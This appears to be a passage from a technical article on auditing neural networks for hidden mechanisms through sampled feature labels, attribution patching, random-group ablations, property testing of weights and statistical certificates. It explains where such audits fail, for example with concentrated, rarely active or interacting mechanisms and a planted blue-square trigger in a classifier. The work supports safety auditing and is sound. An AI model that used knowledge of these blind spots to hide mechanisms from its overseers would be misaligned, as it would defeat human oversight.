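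A random sample has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1,000 features, the auditor would expect ten false alarms and 0.09 correct detections. Using the flagged share to estimate prevalence would give 1%, a hundred times the true figure. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much unless the auditor knows their rate very precisely. If the false-alarm rate is 1% but the auditor believes it is 0.9%, the corrected estimate of prevalence is still twelve times too high.

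### Retesting flagged components

The natural reply is that a flag is only the start of an investigation. The auditor can alter each flagged component and check whether the behaviour changes. Suppose this causal test also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent of those in the labels. For the Gemma list, the expected numbers are:

| Stage | Relevant features | Irrelevant features | Share relevant |
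|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 43 | 425,941 | 0.01% |
| Flagged from labels | 38 | 4,259 | 0.9% |
| Pass one causal test | 35 | 43 | 45% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 31 | 0.4 | 99% |

This is a good reply, since the auditor needs to run causal tests on only about 1% of the list. With so few tests to run, the auditor can also tolerate some false alarms from labels. A more cautious labelling method would produce fewer false alarms but would probably miss more of the relevant features.

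Anthropic researchers tested the label of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a computer program. It was also active on other mistakes in code, such as division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English, so they broadened the label to errors in code. They then raised the feature's activity while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an error message. When they set its activity to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault.

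The calculation is less reliable if both tests share a weakness. Repeating a similar ablation may repeat the same mistake, so the second test should use different prompts or a different kind of intervention. Backup components can completely hide the effect of an ablation. Raising a feature's activity avoids that problem, but it shows what the feature can do at an artificial strength, which may differ from what it normally does. If no known prompt triggers a behaviour, the auditor may have nothing to ablate and no clear sign of success.

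Retesting also can't recover features that the first reading missed. In the Gemma example, about four relevant features never reach the shortlist because their labels don't attract attention, and any that the SAE failed to learn were never on the list of components.

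## Testing many components at once and bounding what was missed

So far, the main reason to sample has been that testing every component is impractical. But software can estimate every component's effect on a behaviour in three passes through the model, which seems to make sampling unnecessary. An auditor could score every component, study those with the highest scores and ignore the rest.

Studying only the components with high scores is often a good plan. However, the scores are approximations, so this plan would miss an important component with a low score. Testing random groups of components can put an upper bound on how large such a missed effect could be.

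### Scoring every component with a gradient

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would measure. Suppose a model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and should continue with "Spain". Activation patching would need a separate run for each component, set to the value it takes when the city is Beijing. Attribution patching uses a formula instead:

estimated effect = (activity for Beijing − activity for Barcelona) × gradient

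The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the component's activity moves slightly away from its Barcelona value. Two forward passes, one for each city, give all the activities, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The number of passes does not depend on the number of components.

The formula approximates the output as a linear function of each component's activity. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this approximation hides a large effect.

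One is saturated attention. Suppose an attention weight depends on a matching score z through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−z), and patching changes z from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the formula gives a change of only −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02.

The other is cancellation between routes. A component might add 1.0 to the output directly and subtract 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 11%, the two routes almost cancel and the estimated effect is about 0.001.

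The improved version, AtP*, addresses each problem. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less compute than two forward passes. To reveal cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer that subtracts 0.9 makes the direct contribution of 1.0 visible.

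In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using gradient scores to find the largest effects took fewer runs than any other method Kramár and colleagues tried. False positives mattered little, because patching a high-scoring component shows whether its effect is real.

The scores are less reliable in some other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in π0.5, a robot-control model (r = 0.089). AtP* was also the gradient method that did poorly at finding backup heads in Gong and colleagues' tests.

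### Estimating every effect from random groups

An auditor can check the scores without patching every component separately. In each run, the auditor patches every component with probability p, independently of the others, and records the change in the output. After m runs, the estimate for any one component is

estimated effect = (average change in runs that patched it) − (average change in runs that didn't)

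The other components are equally likely to be in either set of runs, so their effects cancel on average. About mp runs patch the component and m(1 − p) don't. If the change varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is

√(σ²/(mp) + σ²/(m(1 − p))) = σ/√(mp(1 − p))

With σ = 0.1, p = 0.1 and m = 10,000, the standard error is 0.1/30, or about 0.003. The same 10,000 runs give an estimate this precise for every component. If neurons were patched one at a time, 10,000 runs would cover about 2% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on a single prompt.

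Much of the variation between runs comes from which other components are in the group. If effects simply add up and the prompt stays the same, σ² is about p(1 − p)Σx², and the standard error becomes

√(Σx²/m) = T/√(km)

where T is the total effect and k is the effective number of components.

In the concentrated model from earlier, five of 1,000 components have an effect of 20 and the rest have none. With 200 group runs, the standard error of each component's score is about 3. The five large components stand out, since the highest of the other 995 scores would typically be around 10 by chance. Testing a random sample of 200 components individually would find all five only 0.03% of the time.

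In the diffuse model, where every effect is 0.1, the standard error after 200 runs is 0.22. That is too large to rank the components, but small enough to show that none of them has an effect much above 1.

### The audit of low-scoring components

Kramár and colleagues use this idea to limit what AtP* could have missed:

1. Score all components and set aside the K highest for individual testing.
2. Patch random subsets of all the components and estimate every effect as above.
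3. For each component outside the top K, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.
4. Find the smallest θ that the test rejects for all of them.

Here the auditor tries to reject the hypothesis that a large effect is still there, whereas researchers usually try to reject the hypothesis that an effect is zero. An election auditor similarly starts by assuming that the wrong candidate won and tries to reject that assumption.

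The test is Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of runs to have different variances:

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of runs that patched the component and s₁ is their standard deviation, and n₀ and s₀ are the same quantities for the other runs. Suppose the estimate is 0.004 and the standard error is 0.0033. For θ = 0.01, t is 1.8 and the p-value is about 0.036, so the auditor can reject an effect of 0.01 or more at 95% confidence.

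The p-value for the whole remainder is the largest of the individual p-values, because the auditor has to reject a large effect for every component. The test therefore needs no further correction for the number of components, though the bound gets looser as that number grows. If none of 458,752 neurons had any effect, the largest estimate would still typically be nearly five standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.0033, the 95% bound would be about 0.02.

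Kramár and colleagues tried the audit on Pythia-12B with K = 1,024, at confidence levels from 90% to 99.9%. For a single pair of prompts, the bound fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect outside the top 1,024. For a broader set of prompt pairs, AtP* had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling with more runs. Auditing the broader set also took much less compute than patching each of the 1,024 components on every pair, because each audit run can use a different pair.

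In their introduction, Kramár and colleagues describe patching random subsets of the components outside the top K, but their algorithm also samples the top K. Excluding them should tighten the bound, since the largest effects add the most noise.

The bound applies to effects averaged over the chosen prompts. One of the sets has 120 prompt pairs built from six names, and Kramár and colleagues noticed a few components that responded only to a particular name. A component with an effect of 1 on just one of the 120 pairs has an average effect of 0.008, well below a bound of 0.02. An auditor worried about rare behaviour would need prompts that produce it.

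### When effects don't add up

The audit assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. If pairs of components interact, Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate for a component is wrong by

p × (sum of its interactions with all other components)

Small groups therefore give less biased estimates. The experiments used p = 1% and 3%, after larger values consistently did worse. But even at 1%, a group would contain about 4,600 of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so many small interactions could still add up to a large error.

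Small groups also make it harder to find interchangeable components, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that can each do the same job. A bound near zero is correct for each head, but it doesn't bound the pair's combined effect. With p = 0.1, about ten of 1,000 runs would remove both heads. No other head is likely to be in all ten, so the pair would be easy to identify. With p = 0.01, only one run in 10,000 would remove both.

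Interactions between components in real networks can be substantial. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, altered pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect on a measure of gender bias differed from the sum of the separate effects. They argue that linear approximations don't hold in general.

An alternative is to search for a set of components with a large joint effect. This method lets each component be partly patched, adjusts all the amounts together by gradient descent, and gradually pushes each amount towards 0 or 1. On GPT-2 medium, it was 229 times faster than repeatedly adding the single best component, and the results were nearly as good.

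*ProxySPEX* (2025) models the interactions directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, mattered more in deeper layers. Choosing which heads to keep with this method preserved more accuracy than choosing them with an additive one.

### Predicting the result of a joint ablation

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, accept that an additive model is wrong and ask how well it predicts anyway. Their method, COAR, ablates random sets of components and fits a linear regression to the results:

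predicted output = b + sum of the weights of the components left in place

The tests covered three image classifiers, ablating 10% of the components at a time in ResNet-18 and 5% in the other two. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs when new random sets of the same size were ablated. For comparison, it includes predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating components one at a time, and by adding up gradient estimates.

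| Model | Components | Ablation runs | COAR | One at a time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The additive model does fairly well when fitted to joint ablations. Adding up single ablations does worse, which is another reason not to treat their sum as the components' total effect. But in every case COAR used more runs than there were components, so it didn't save computation over testing each one. Its weights also describe a component's average effect when 5% or 10% of the model is already ablated, which may differ from its effect in the intact model.

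COAR can locate a hidden mechanism if the auditor knows what triggers it. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which half of the airplane images contained a blue square. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%, because the model tended to call them airplanes. Since they knew about the square, they could make ten pairs of images with and without it, which they used to find 25 components to ablate. Ablating these components raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and lowered accuracy on the others by about one percentage point.

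Group ablation also helps when single ablations show little. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models that answer questions about images. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, 80% of cases had no single head that accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. Yet in all ten, linear models fitted to group ablations explained more than 77% of the variation on average.

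If only a few components matter, the researcher can find them with fewer runs than there are components. The usual tool is the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranked 1,152 heads from 200 runs, each of which ablated about 5% of the heads. It treats the additive model, which sums the heads' separate effects, only as a way to rank them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on few heads mattering and on their effects adding up. It compares its method with a greedy search, which tests every head, removes the most important one and starts again. Finding five heads among 1,024 by greedy search would take about 5,000 evaluations of the model. The lasso loses its advantage when a behaviour depends on many small effects, because it then has too few runs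 to separate them.

### Searching in blocks

Kramár and colleagues also tested fixed blocks as an alternative to random groups. The researcher patches each block once, then tests the members of the blocks with the largest effects. A hierarchical version divides each block into smaller ones. If exactly one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B mattered, a search that divided every block into three would find it in about 36 runs, three at each of 12 levels.

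A block search can fail if a block contains two components with effects of +1 and −1, because the effects cancel and the block appears to do nothing. Random groups avoid this problem by separating the two components in many of the runs. Block searches also require more computation as the number of prompts grows. When gradients are unsuitable, Kramár and colleagues suggest using blocks for a single pair of prompts and random subsets for many pairs.

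### Adaptive sampling in Neuron Shapley

An older method, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), decides which components to keep testing as the results come in. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A researcher removes components one after another in a random order and records how much performance drops at each removal. A component's Shapley value is its average drop over all possible orders. If two heads are interchangeable, performance drops only when the second is removed, so each gets half the credit.

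There are far too many orders of removing components to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled orders and saved computation in two ways. They stopped following an order once the network had lost so many components that it no longer worked. They also kept a confidence interval for each component's value and continued sampling only the components whose interval included the 100th-largest value, since it was still unclear whether these belonged in the top 100. On a small image classifier, each change cut the computation roughly tenfold.

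In Inception-v3, a larger classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same sampling scheme.

Adaptive sampling is efficient because it quickly stops testing components that look unimportant, so the choice of performance measure matters a great deal in a safety audit. If the measure is overall accuracy, a filter that matters only for a rare behaviour will have a low value, and the method will stop testing it early.

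### Correcting the scores for curvature

Better scores would leave less for an audit to find. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which lets the output curve instead of following a straight line:

corrected estimate = first-order estimate + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activity, and H (the Hessian) describes how the gradient changes with that activity. This curvature, calculated through the entire network after the component, was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself. The two were almost uncorrelated, so fixes based only on the component miss most of the error.

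For the saturated attention weight described earlier, the correction changes the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, still far from the true −0.88, because the patch is too large for a single step. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each gives −0.92.

Real models show a similar pattern. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

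| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Factual recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 51% | 49% |

In Pythia-410M, the single step overshoots and makes the estimates much worse. On factual recall, where the second prompt replaced one word with a random one, even five steps leave an error of about half the range.

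The correction also needs separate backward passes for each component, whereas attribution patching scores all components with one. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only components with a high reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, correcting only these components captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components.

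The correction helped most with heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, it recovered all 20 heads with the largest patching effects, while attribution patching recovered 19. Head L4H11, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. This comparison treats activation patching as the truth, so closer agreement with it wouldn't reveal a backup head that has no effect until other heads are removed.

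### When to inspect components at random

Every method in this section needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and a number that measures it, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has neither. Scores also can't answer questions that aren't about effects, such as how many components people can describe. Liu and Han studied that question by drawing components at random, because only a person could judge each one.

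Random components are a useful comparison group even when every component has a score, because the scores can be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. One natural way to code a head ablation zeroes numbers after the layer has already mixed its heads together. The resulting effects had almost no correlation with those from the correct code (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. With the correct code, ablating the top five heads had larger effects on new prompts than ablating random heads or heads from matching layers, although it was less clear that the top five heads' role was specific to the task.

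A random sample can also correct attribution patching scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one prompt, attribution patching tends to be wrong in the same direction for many components. In Gemma-2-9B, they exactly measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Some were a random sample, stratified by score, and the rest were the highest-scoring neurons. They added the median error of the random sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.

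The table compares this with using all 256 measurements on the highest-scoring neurons, with and without a correction based on those neurons' errors. The average error is given relative to the version without the correction.

| Task | Highest scores only | Corrected using the highest scores | Corrected using a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual recall | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
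| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Errors in the highest-scoring neurons poorly predict errors in the rest, and using them for correction nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks. This is strong evidence for random selection when the auditor wants to learn about unmeasured components. Random selection matters most for totals, because an error of 0.001 in the same direction for all 14,336 neurons would add up to about 14.

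Both approaches identified the top ten neurons almost perfectly, so the random sample made little difference for finding the largest effects. Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit from 32 to 64 random measurements out of 256. An auditor who wants both the top components and a good estimate for the rest could therefore reasonably start by reserving an eighth to a quarter of the tests for random draws.

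## A theorem on judging a network from a few sampled weights

The tests described so far run the whole network and measure its output. A recent theorem is about judging a network from a random sample of its weights instead, the numbers that determine how strongly one node affects the next. For some questions, the size of this sample doesn't depend on the size of the network. But the theorem covers only simple networks, and this method can't detect a mechanism that depends on a few weights.

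### Property testing

The theorem comes from property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies approximate decisions about huge objects. Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* gives the standard definition. A tester reads a small part of an object and must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the object has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the object is ε-far from having it. An object is ε-far if more than a fraction ε of its entries would have to change to give it the property. If the object lacks the property but is not ε-far from having it, the tester may give either answer.

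Suppose the object is a list of a million bits and the property is that every bit is 0. With ε = 1%, a list far from having the property contains more than 10,000 ones, and a random sample of 110 bits has at least a 2/3 chance of including one. This calculation uses the basic formula for power, with ε as the assumed prevalence. A list with a single 1 doesn't have the property but isn't far from having it, so a correct tester may accept it.

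### When a network is far from always outputting 0

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, apply this idea to networks whose weights a tester can look up one at a time. Their simplest network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, one layer of m hidden nodes (neurons) and a single output:

f(x) = 1 if w · ReLU(Ax) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The matrix A contains the nm weights from inputs to hidden nodes, and the vector w contains the m weights from hidden nodes to the output. All weights lie between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The main property tested is that the network outputs 0 on every input. If an output of 1 stood for a forbidden action, a network with this property would never take that action.

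Their definition of distance has two parameters. A network is (ε, δ)-close to always outputting 0 if someone could change at most εnm entries of A and at most εm entries of w to get a network f′ with

Pr[f′(x) = 1] ≤ δ

where x is a uniformly random input. Otherwise the network is (ε, δ)-far. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden nodes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the network is close if changing up to 100,000 weights in A and 100 in w could make it output 0 on at least 99% of inputs.

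### The theorem and the algorithm

Czumaj and Sohler prove that a tester can distinguish a network that always outputs 0 from one that is (ε, δ)-far, with an error probability of at most λ in each case, by reading

O(ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶)

weights. The notation O(...) leaves out a constant factor. The formula contains neither n nor m. It doesn't contain δ either, although δ must be at least e^(−n/16), and ε must be between 1/m and 1/2.

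Deciding exactly whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a network with three hidden nodes. Two of the nodes lower the output if the groups are unequal, and the third raises it slightly, so the output is 1 only for an exact split. The third node is the only one with a positive output weight, so setting that weight to 0 makes the network always output 0. In a larger network with many idle hidden nodes, this is a tiny change, so the network counts as close to one that always outputs 0, and the tester may give either answer.

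The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw s input nodes and t hidden nodes at random.
2. Read the weights between them and the weights from the sampled hidden nodes to the output, which makes (s + 1)t weights in all.
3. Multiply the output of this small network by nm/(st) to make up for the missing nodes.
4. Subtract a bias of εnm/16.
5. Reject if any setting of the s inputs gives a result above 0, and accept otherwise.

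### Why it works

Before the final conversion to 0 or 1, a network's output value is at most nm. The proof first shows that for a far network, this value exceeds εnm/8 on at least one input. With ε = 0.1, that threshold is 1.25% of the maximum.

To see why, suppose the output is at most εnm/8 on every input. If at most εm output weights are positive, setting them all to 0 makes the network always output 0, so it is close. If there are more, choose εm of them (rounded down), change each to −1, and set every weight into the hidden nodes they come from to 1. Each of these nodes now subtracts the number of ones in the input from the output. A random input has more than n/4 ones except with probability at most e^(−n/16), so the changes lower the output by at least εnm/8 on nearly every input. The output is then not positive on those inputs, so the network is again close.

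The next step is to show that the sample preserves this large output. For a fixed input, the output is a sum over hidden nodes, each contributing at most n, and the value of each hidden node is a sum over inputs, each contributing at most 1. Random samples estimate sums of bounded terms well, so with high probability the small network's scaled output is within εnm/16 of the true value. The scaled output therefore stays above the bias, and the tester rejects.

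A network that always outputs 0 must pass for all 2^s settings of the sampled inputs. Each setting becomes an input of the full network when every unsampled input is set to 0. The full network's output on that input is at most 0, so only the sampling of hidden nodes can cause a false rejection. Keeping the sampling error below the bias for all 2^s settings requires t to be about s/ε². Since s is about 1/ε², t is about 1/ε⁴ and st is about 1/ε⁶.

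### How large the network has to be

The table gives the value of the formula for λ = 0.05, without the constant factor. The last column shows the width at which a network with equal numbers of inputs and hidden nodes has that many weights.

| ε | Weights to read, before constants | Inputs and hidden nodes for equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 330,000 | 580 |
| 0.1 | 28 million | 5,300 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 billion | 48,000 |
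| 0.01 | 58 trillion | 7.6 million |

The constants make the requirement far larger. At ε = 0.1, the published algorithm samples about 556 million inputs and 57 trillion hidden nodes, and so reads about 3 × 10²² weights. Czumaj and Sohler didn't try to make the constants small, but even the smallest samples that satisfy the conditions in their proof are about 6.2 million inputs and 220 billion hidden nodes, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ weights. By comparison, one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. An auditor of any network that exists today would do better to read every weight.

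The last step, after reading the weights, is to check every setting of the sampled inputs. With 6.2 million inputs, there are 2^(6.2 million) settings. This number doesn't grow with the network, but no computer could try them all, so the theorem is useful for showing what a sample can reveal in principle.

### Sampling weights and sampling inputs

An evaluator could instead run the network on random inputs and check whether it ever outputs 1. This is much easier if δ is 1%. A far network outputs 1 on more than 1% of inputs, since otherwise it would count as close without any changes. Testing 299 random inputs therefore has a 95% chance of producing at least one 1 if the network is far.

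The weight test works better than random inputs when the bad output is extremely rare, as an example from Czumaj and Sohler shows. In one version, a network has a million inputs and a million hidden nodes. One group of 10,000 inputs pushes the output up through 10,000 hidden nodes, and a second group of 20,000 inputs pushes it down through 20,000 others. The output is 1 only if the first group has more than twice as many active inputs as the second. On average it has half as many, so a random input produces a 1 with a probability below one in 10⁵⁴². Testing random inputs would in practice never reveal the problem, but the network counts as far from always outputting 0 at ε = 10⁻⁶, so the theorem guarantees that the weight test would reject it. In general, the number of random inputs needed grows exponentially with n, while the number of weights needed stays fixed. At such a small ε, however,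 that fixed number is over 10³⁸ even ignoring constant factors, and this network has only about 10¹² weights.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose every weight is 0 except for two weights of 1, one from input 1 to a hidden node and one from that node to the output. The network outputs 1 on half of all inputs, and five random inputs would include at least one of these 97% of the time. The weight test always accepts the network, even if the sample includes the whole path. The path adds only 1 to the small network's output, and at ε = 0.1 that could exceed the bias only if st were below 160.

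A mechanism can also be both concentrated and rarely active. If the same hidden node also receives a weight of −1 from 40 other inputs, the network outputs 1 only when input 1 is active and none of the other 40 are. That happens on about one random input in 2.2 trillion. The weight test still accepts the network, and random inputs are very unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Rejecting only with proof

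The tester can wrongly reject a network that always outputs 0, because the sample may leave out hidden nodes that push the output down. A rejection therefore doesn't give the auditor an input on which the full network misbehaves.

Czumaj and Sohler also describe a tester that never makes this mistake. It samples only the inputs and keeps every hidden node, so the full network would also produce any positive output it finds. The number of weights it reads is roughly proportional to m/ε², times a logarithmic factor. For a million inputs and a million hidden nodes, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, their formula gives about 224,000 sampled inputs, or 22% of all the weights. This tester is worse in theory because the number of weights it reads grows with the network, but it still saves work at this size, where the other algorithm would need more nodes than the network has.

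Any tester of this kind must read a number of weights that grows in proportion to m. After an auditor has read m/4 weights, the unread ones can always be set so that the network always outputs 0. If the unread output weights are set to −1 and the other unread weights are chosen to match, each active input lowers the output by at least m/2 through nodes the auditor hasn't looked at. The weights the auditor has read can add back at most m/4. An auditor who has read m/4 weights or fewer therefore can't prove that the network ever outputs 1.

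### Realistic inputs

The theorem measures δ over uniformly random strings of bits, but the prompts that people give a model are nothing like random strings. Czumaj and Sohler therefore consider a tester that has to work for any distribution of inputs and can look up individual bits of inputs drawn from it. They prove that, for every constant k above 1, such a tester must make at least on the order of

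n^(1 − 1/k)

queries. As k increases, this gets close to n.

For k = 2, the proof uses two kinds of network that are hard to tell apart. Networks of the first kind almost certainly output 0 on every input. In the second kind, the input nodes form secret pairs. Both members of a pair have identical weights to the hidden nodes that raise the output, so together they activate those hidden nodes more strongly than two unrelated input nodes would. The input distribution activates one pair at a time, which makes the network output 1. The weights look the same in both kinds until the auditor has queried both members of some pair. This takes about √n queries, for the same reason that a fairly small group of people is likely to include two with the same birthday. Larger secret groups take more queries to find.

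No tester can handle arbitrary inputs while sampling a number of weights that doesn't depend on the network's size. This result covers only testers that must work for every distribution, so an auditor who knows something about the distribution might do better.

### Every network is close to a nearly constant one

Another result shows how coarse this measure of distance is. The OR-function outputs 1 unless every input is 0. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every network of this type is (ε, δ)-close either to always outputting 0 or to the OR-function, as long as ε is at least 1/m and at least

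2 × √(ln(2/δ) / n)

For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the second condition gives about 4.6%. So unless the hidden layer is tiny, changing 4.6% of the weights in each layer can make any such network give the same answer on 99% of random inputs, however complicated its original behaviour.

This is because the output value is rarely far from its average when the inputs are random, so changing a small share of the weights can move that average far enough from 0 to make almost every output the same. Testing whether a network always outputs 0 is still nontrivial, because a network close to the OR-function can be far from always outputting 0. But some other properties become trivial to test, such as monotonicity, which means that turning an input on never changes the output from 1 to 0. The always-0 function and the OR-function are both monotone, so every network is close to a monotone one, and a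 monotonicity tester can accept without reading anything unless ε is very small.

### More layers

Czumaj and Sohler extend the main theorem to networks with ℓ hidden layers. For a fixed number of layers of equal width, the tester reads on the order of

ln⁴(1/(ελ)) / ε^(8ℓ)

weights, again regardless of width. With two hidden layers, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this is about 8 × 10¹⁸ before constants. The theorem also requires wide layers. At δ = 0.01, each would need about 13 billion nodes.

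The number of weights required grows so quickly with depth because sampling errors in one layer carry over into the next. At ε = 0.1, each additional layer multiplies that number by 100 million. The networks in the theorem also lack attention heads and a residual stream, so the result doesn't apply to transformers of any size.

### "Far" means diffuse

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that a random sample will probably miss a mechanism with few components, because its definition of "far" excludes such mechanisms. If at most εm hidden nodes have positive output weights, the network counts as close to one that always outputs 0, whatever those nodes do. With 14,336 hidden nodes and ε = 0.1, up to 1,433 nodes could produce forbidden outputs and the theorem would still allow the tester to accept the network.

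The effective number of components, k, makes this more precise. A far network has an input on which the output exceeds εnm/8. The positive contributions of the hidden nodes on that input must add up to more than this, and none can be larger than n. Since k is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, it must be greater than

(εnm/8) / n = εm/8

At ε = 0.1, the effective number is more than 1.25% of all hidden nodes, so a far network is always diffuse in this sense. But a diffuse network can be close, because many nodes may each contribute so little that their total never exceeds εnm/8. The theorem therefore guarantees detection only for behaviour that is both widespread and strong.

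The guarantee depends on the limit on the weights. Without that limit, a single unsampled node could have an enormous effect, as it could in the earlier estimates of totals.

An auditor could try to cover smaller mechanisms by lowering ε. To rule out the case where 200 of 14,336 hidden nodes are enough, ε must be below 200/14,336, or about 1.4%. The formula then gives about 7 trillion weights, ignoring constant factors. Ruling out a single node would require an ε below 1/m, which the theorem doesn't allow.

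Czumaj and Sohler defend their relaxed standard partly by arguing that people usually want networks to be robust to small changes in their weights. Robustness is a reasonable design goal, but an auditor has to judge the network as it is. A model is still unsafe even if changing a hundred particular weights would make it safe. Goldreich points out that how objects are represented can determine which ones count as close. When distance is the share of weights that differ, two networks can be almost identical and behave completely differently.

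The guarantee is also weak for networks that are nearly safe. The tester is guaranteed to accept a network only if the network outputs 0 on every input, so it may reject one that makes a single harmless exception. A tolerant tester must also accept objects that are close to having the property, and Czumaj and Sohler list tolerant testing of networks among their open questions.

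## The cost of certifying that a small circuit exists or that none does

A random sample of weights or components will usually miss a mechanism that depends on only a few parts, so an auditor who suspects such a mechanism has to search for it and then show that it works. He et al. calculate how many tests this takes and how many more are needed to show that nothing smaller would work. Their audits sample prompts at random but find the attention heads by searching.

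### Certificates

The earlier result that three heads carry the answer to indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small comes from a test on pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In the example about Anna and Tom, the model should answer "Anna" if Tom gives the ball and "Tom" if Anna does. The auditor runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads with their outputs at the last token of the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "Tom" to "Anna".

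The success rate μ of a set of heads is the share of prompt pairs on which the swap works. A set is sufficient if μ is above a threshold τ, usually 90%. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

A certificate for a claim such as "at most three heads suffice" is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that an auditor following the rule ever asserts it is at most α, whatever the network and however the auditor chooses each test. In most cases, He and colleagues use an α of 5%.

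Auditors often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid under this practice, because it assumes that the auditor fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid under repeated checking, but each one covers a single score for a circuit that somebody has already proposed. The certificates in He et al. cover claims about every possible circuit of a given size.

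A simple certificate for one set of heads works like a bet. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and guesses a success rate above the threshold, say 95%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 × (0.05/0.10) = 1

The score then doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. So the auditor can check the score after every test and assert the claim as soon as the score reaches 20. The certificates in the study combine many guesses, so they don't depend on any single guess being good.

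### The information distance

The evidence builds up slowly if the network is hard to tell apart from one in which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this with the information distance:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ under θ, Pₐ under θ′) ]

θ is the network's mechanism, the rule by which each of its states produces the next, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of test, in this case a set of heads to swap. The auditor devotes a share wₐ of the tests to it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. The KL divergence is zero if each outcome has the same probability under both mechanisms. D* is the average evidence per test against the falsifying mechanism hardest to distinguish from θ, when the auditor divides the tests to make that average as large as possible.

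Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

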